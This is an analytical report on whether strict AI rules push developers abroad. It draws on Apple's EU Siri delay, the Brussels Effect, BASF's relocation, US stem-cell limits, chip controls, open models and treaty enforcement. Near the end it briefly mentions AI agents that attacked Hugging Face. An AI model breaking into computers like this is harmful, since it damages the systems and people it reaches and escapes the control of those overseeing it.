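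Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their products to rivals. It gave the same reason in June 2026 for withholding Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the law would force it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without essential protections. Apple had proposed phasing in an intermediary program over 18 months, but the European Commission rejected the proposal. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side holds the other responsible.

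Apple has withheld Siri AI from some devices in Europe without leaving the market, and Mac users there still get it. In October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman expected iPhone users to wait at least five more months. According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), he sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. If he is right, the absence of a product is weak evidence that the company could not comply.

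None of these cases involved moving a laboratory. The companies already did most of their development outside the EU, and a rule on selling gave them no reason to change that.

### When a large market exports its rules

A rule on selling can also affect people in other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines when companies would apply EU rules worldwide. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. Leaving would mean giving up a lot of profit, since the paper estimates the EU's share of the global AI market at no less than 15%. If the company stays, it then decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for other countries.

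Suppose the company that makes $8 billion a year in profit abroad has to comply with a rule in its home market. Selling the compliant model abroad would cut that profit to $7.5 billion, because the model refuses some requests. If a second, unrestricted model costs $1 billion a year to train and maintain, the company makes more by selling the compliant one everywhere. But if it can comply with a filter that it switches off for foreign users, a second version costs almost nothing and the rule has no effect abroad.

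What a developer has to bound therefore also affects whether a rule spreads abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expect rules to spread more easily when compliance requires changes early in development. Leaving chemistry out of a model's training data would be such a change, whereas restricting one deployment usually would not. They cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two rights from EU privacy law, to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. But they doubted that much of the Digital Markets Act would spread, and Apple's separate treatment of European iPhones is consistent with that.

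Siegmann and Anderljung think prohibitions are generally unlikely to spread through companies' choices, because they leave no compliant product to sell abroad. A severe task bound would have a similar weakness. If it turned a general assistant into an office tool and cut foreign profit from $8 billion to $3 billion, the company would pay for a second model to sell abroad. A moderate bound can spread from a large market much more easily than one that removes generality.

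They also expected little effect on Chinese companies, most of which did not operate abroad in 2022. Chinese models now have many foreign users, but a developer that gives its model away has little European profit to lose.

### Threats to leave

Companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the threat may have been part of the lobbying. A few days later Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several offices in the EU.

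During the debate over SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Wiener replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were, so moving would not help unless a company also gave up its Californian customers. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law requires so little that avoiding it would hardly justify the cost of moving.

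### BASF's plant scientists

The German chemical company BASF moved some of its research abroad. In January 2012 it announced that it would move its plant-science headquarters from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and close sites in Germany and Sweden. It would also stop developing genetically modified crops meant to be grown only in Europe, including a blight-resistant potato. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, according to its press release, reproduced in GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012). The division's president also cited regulatory conditions, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012).

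The EU's moratorium on approvals had ended years earlier, and BASF already had permission for farmers to grow its Amflora potato. Even with that permission, BASF doubted that it could find a profitable market. A year later, it gave up its remaining European applications for potatoes.

Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that BASF was moving its biotech research to the United States, but the shift appears smaller in the company's own figures. BASF planned to transfer 123 posts, mainly to Raleigh, and abolish 78, for a net loss of 140 posts in Europe. So about 60 of the transferred posts apparently left Europe, out of a division of about 840 people, and a similar number moved within Europe. BASF was also strengthening its research in Berlin and Ghent.

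BASF also moved to a place it knew, having run plant science near Raleigh since 1998. In February 2012, it announced a further $33 million investment there (BASF, 2012). Even after the move, BASF cut about half of the division's 700 research posts in 2016, including 140 in North America and 180 in Europe (BASF, 2016). Europe therefore still had at least 180 of these posts before the cuts, four years after the move.

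In this case, development moved to where the customers were. Farmers in the Americas wanted the crops, and researchers had to breed and test them for American fields. But an AI company can serve customers on another continent over the internet, so losing one market gives it less reason to move its researchers.

### American stem-cell research

American stem-cell research is a better test of restrictions on the work itself. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money.

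*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect through citations. It counted how often later papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on these cells. For comparison, it did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Scientists discovered RNA interference at about the same time, and the policy did not affect it. If American citations of the stem-cell papers fell behind foreign ones, without a similar change for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

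American output was 35–40% below the expected level after the policy, but most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners. Scientists with less money and fewer contacts had more difficulty working around the limits.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, about the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. This is compatible with the earlier result because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years, so a shortfall in that period barely affects the total.

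The location of the work changed more than the amount. U.S. states spent $250 million on this research in 2007, and the work became concentrated in a few of them, above all California and Massachusetts. Nearly 30% of the American papers had a foreign co-author, often from a country with permissive rules. People in the field in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that they saw American reluctance as an opportunity.

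A licence that nobody could get would be harsher than a funding limit, because private money would not help. Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, where law or prevailing norms constrained research on embryonic stem cells. These countries contributed to 11% of the papers in that field but to at least 25% in each comparison field. Permissive countries had a larger share than usual. A national prohibition can therefore greatly reduce research at home, and other countries may do much of it instead, even if few scientists emigrate.

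### Chips, open models and remote access

A trained AI model is a file, and a company could copy it to another country in hours. But training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, with China well behind, so a developer leaving America would find few places with comparable computing power.

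Governments can also make moving harder. Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The United States and its allies could refuse to supply a country that sheltered developers. A chip's response time could also help reveal its location. A chip that answers a coded message within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. After the Fable 5 order, an American company could hardly assume that its government would let it take a frontier model abroad.

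However, researchers can use foreign computers without moving. A team in London could train a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Chinese companies have already rented computing power in Southeast Asia to use American chips they could not import. A rule on AI development has to cover the people who direct the work as well as the place where the chips run, or companies could avoid it by switching to a foreign cloud provider.

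Remote access weakens rules on selling too. Individuals can hide their location, as Italians did when they lost access to ChatGPT. A hospital would probably not risk its licence that way, so a sales ban would restrict institutions much more than private users. Regulators can fine a foreign company that has an office or paying customers in their country, but they have little power over one with neither. Aguirre considers enforcement of the EU AI Act against American firms weak, even though many of them have offices and paying customers in the EU.

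Open-weight models are even harder to keep out because anyone can download them. The best ones are Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. If the United States and Europe banned their own general assistants, a small company with suitable computers could run a Chinese one.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, but the controls would not restrict most of this trade. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A Western ban could therefore leave Chinese companies free to serve many of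 the same customers.

### Would an international ban hold?

Aguirre accepts that a company can generally avoid a local ban by moving. He concludes that countries must agree to prohibit superintelligence, while each can manage less dangerous systems itself. Each government could enforce the agreed limits on its own territory, so this would not require a world regulator. He expects that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate in checking compliance.

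Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their proposed treaty would therefore start with those two countries and draw in others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden data centres by tracking chip sales, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers.

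One criticism is that enforcement inside China would be fragile. ControlAI's plan relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics, which China's one-party system does not offer. Beijing also depends on local officials for enforcement, and they gain from growth and investment in their areas. Under a 2013–2017 air-pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a successful AI company might protect it in the same way. The company could also train several models, each below the computation limit, and combine them.

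These are good reasons not to rely on reports from a Chinese regulator, but they don't rule out every agreement. International inspectors already visit civil nuclear sites in China. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments distrust each other, so their proposed treaty would support each government's independent efforts to check compliance and give inspectors physical access to the chips.

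A government could also change its mind. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips than it will once it can make enough of its own. The United States might be even less willing to join, since Scher and colleagues list losing its lead in AI among the drawbacks of their proposal.

### What happens to the safety gain

If a company moves its development abroad, the world keeps most of the benefits of its products and most of the dangers, so the requirement causes less economic loss but also improves safety less. The home country loses jobs and tax revenue, and its government can see less of what the company is doing.

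A rule on selling AI systems in a country can still prevent harm there after a company leaves. An AI system that recommends insulin doses cannot give the country's patients the wrong dose if it no longer serves them. The rule offers much less protection against systems that break into computers, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done so from any country with an internet connection.

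A national rule could lose its benefit if enough developers moved abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each pose the same risk, and the rule would halve the risk from each one that complies. If they all stay, the total risk falls by 50%. If four move to a country with no rule, it falls by 30%. If weaker security abroad also raises the risk from each of those four by 50%, the total falls by only 10%, and if a fifth developer leaves under the same conditions, it doesn't fall at all. The result would be worse if the companies that left were the most capable.

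A strict rule can therefore protect people less than a milder one that the leading developers would follow. The strict rule may still delay development somewhat, since a developer that moves abroad has to hire staff and find enough chips before it can train a better model. That delay is less useful if the rule also stops safety researchers from running the best models.
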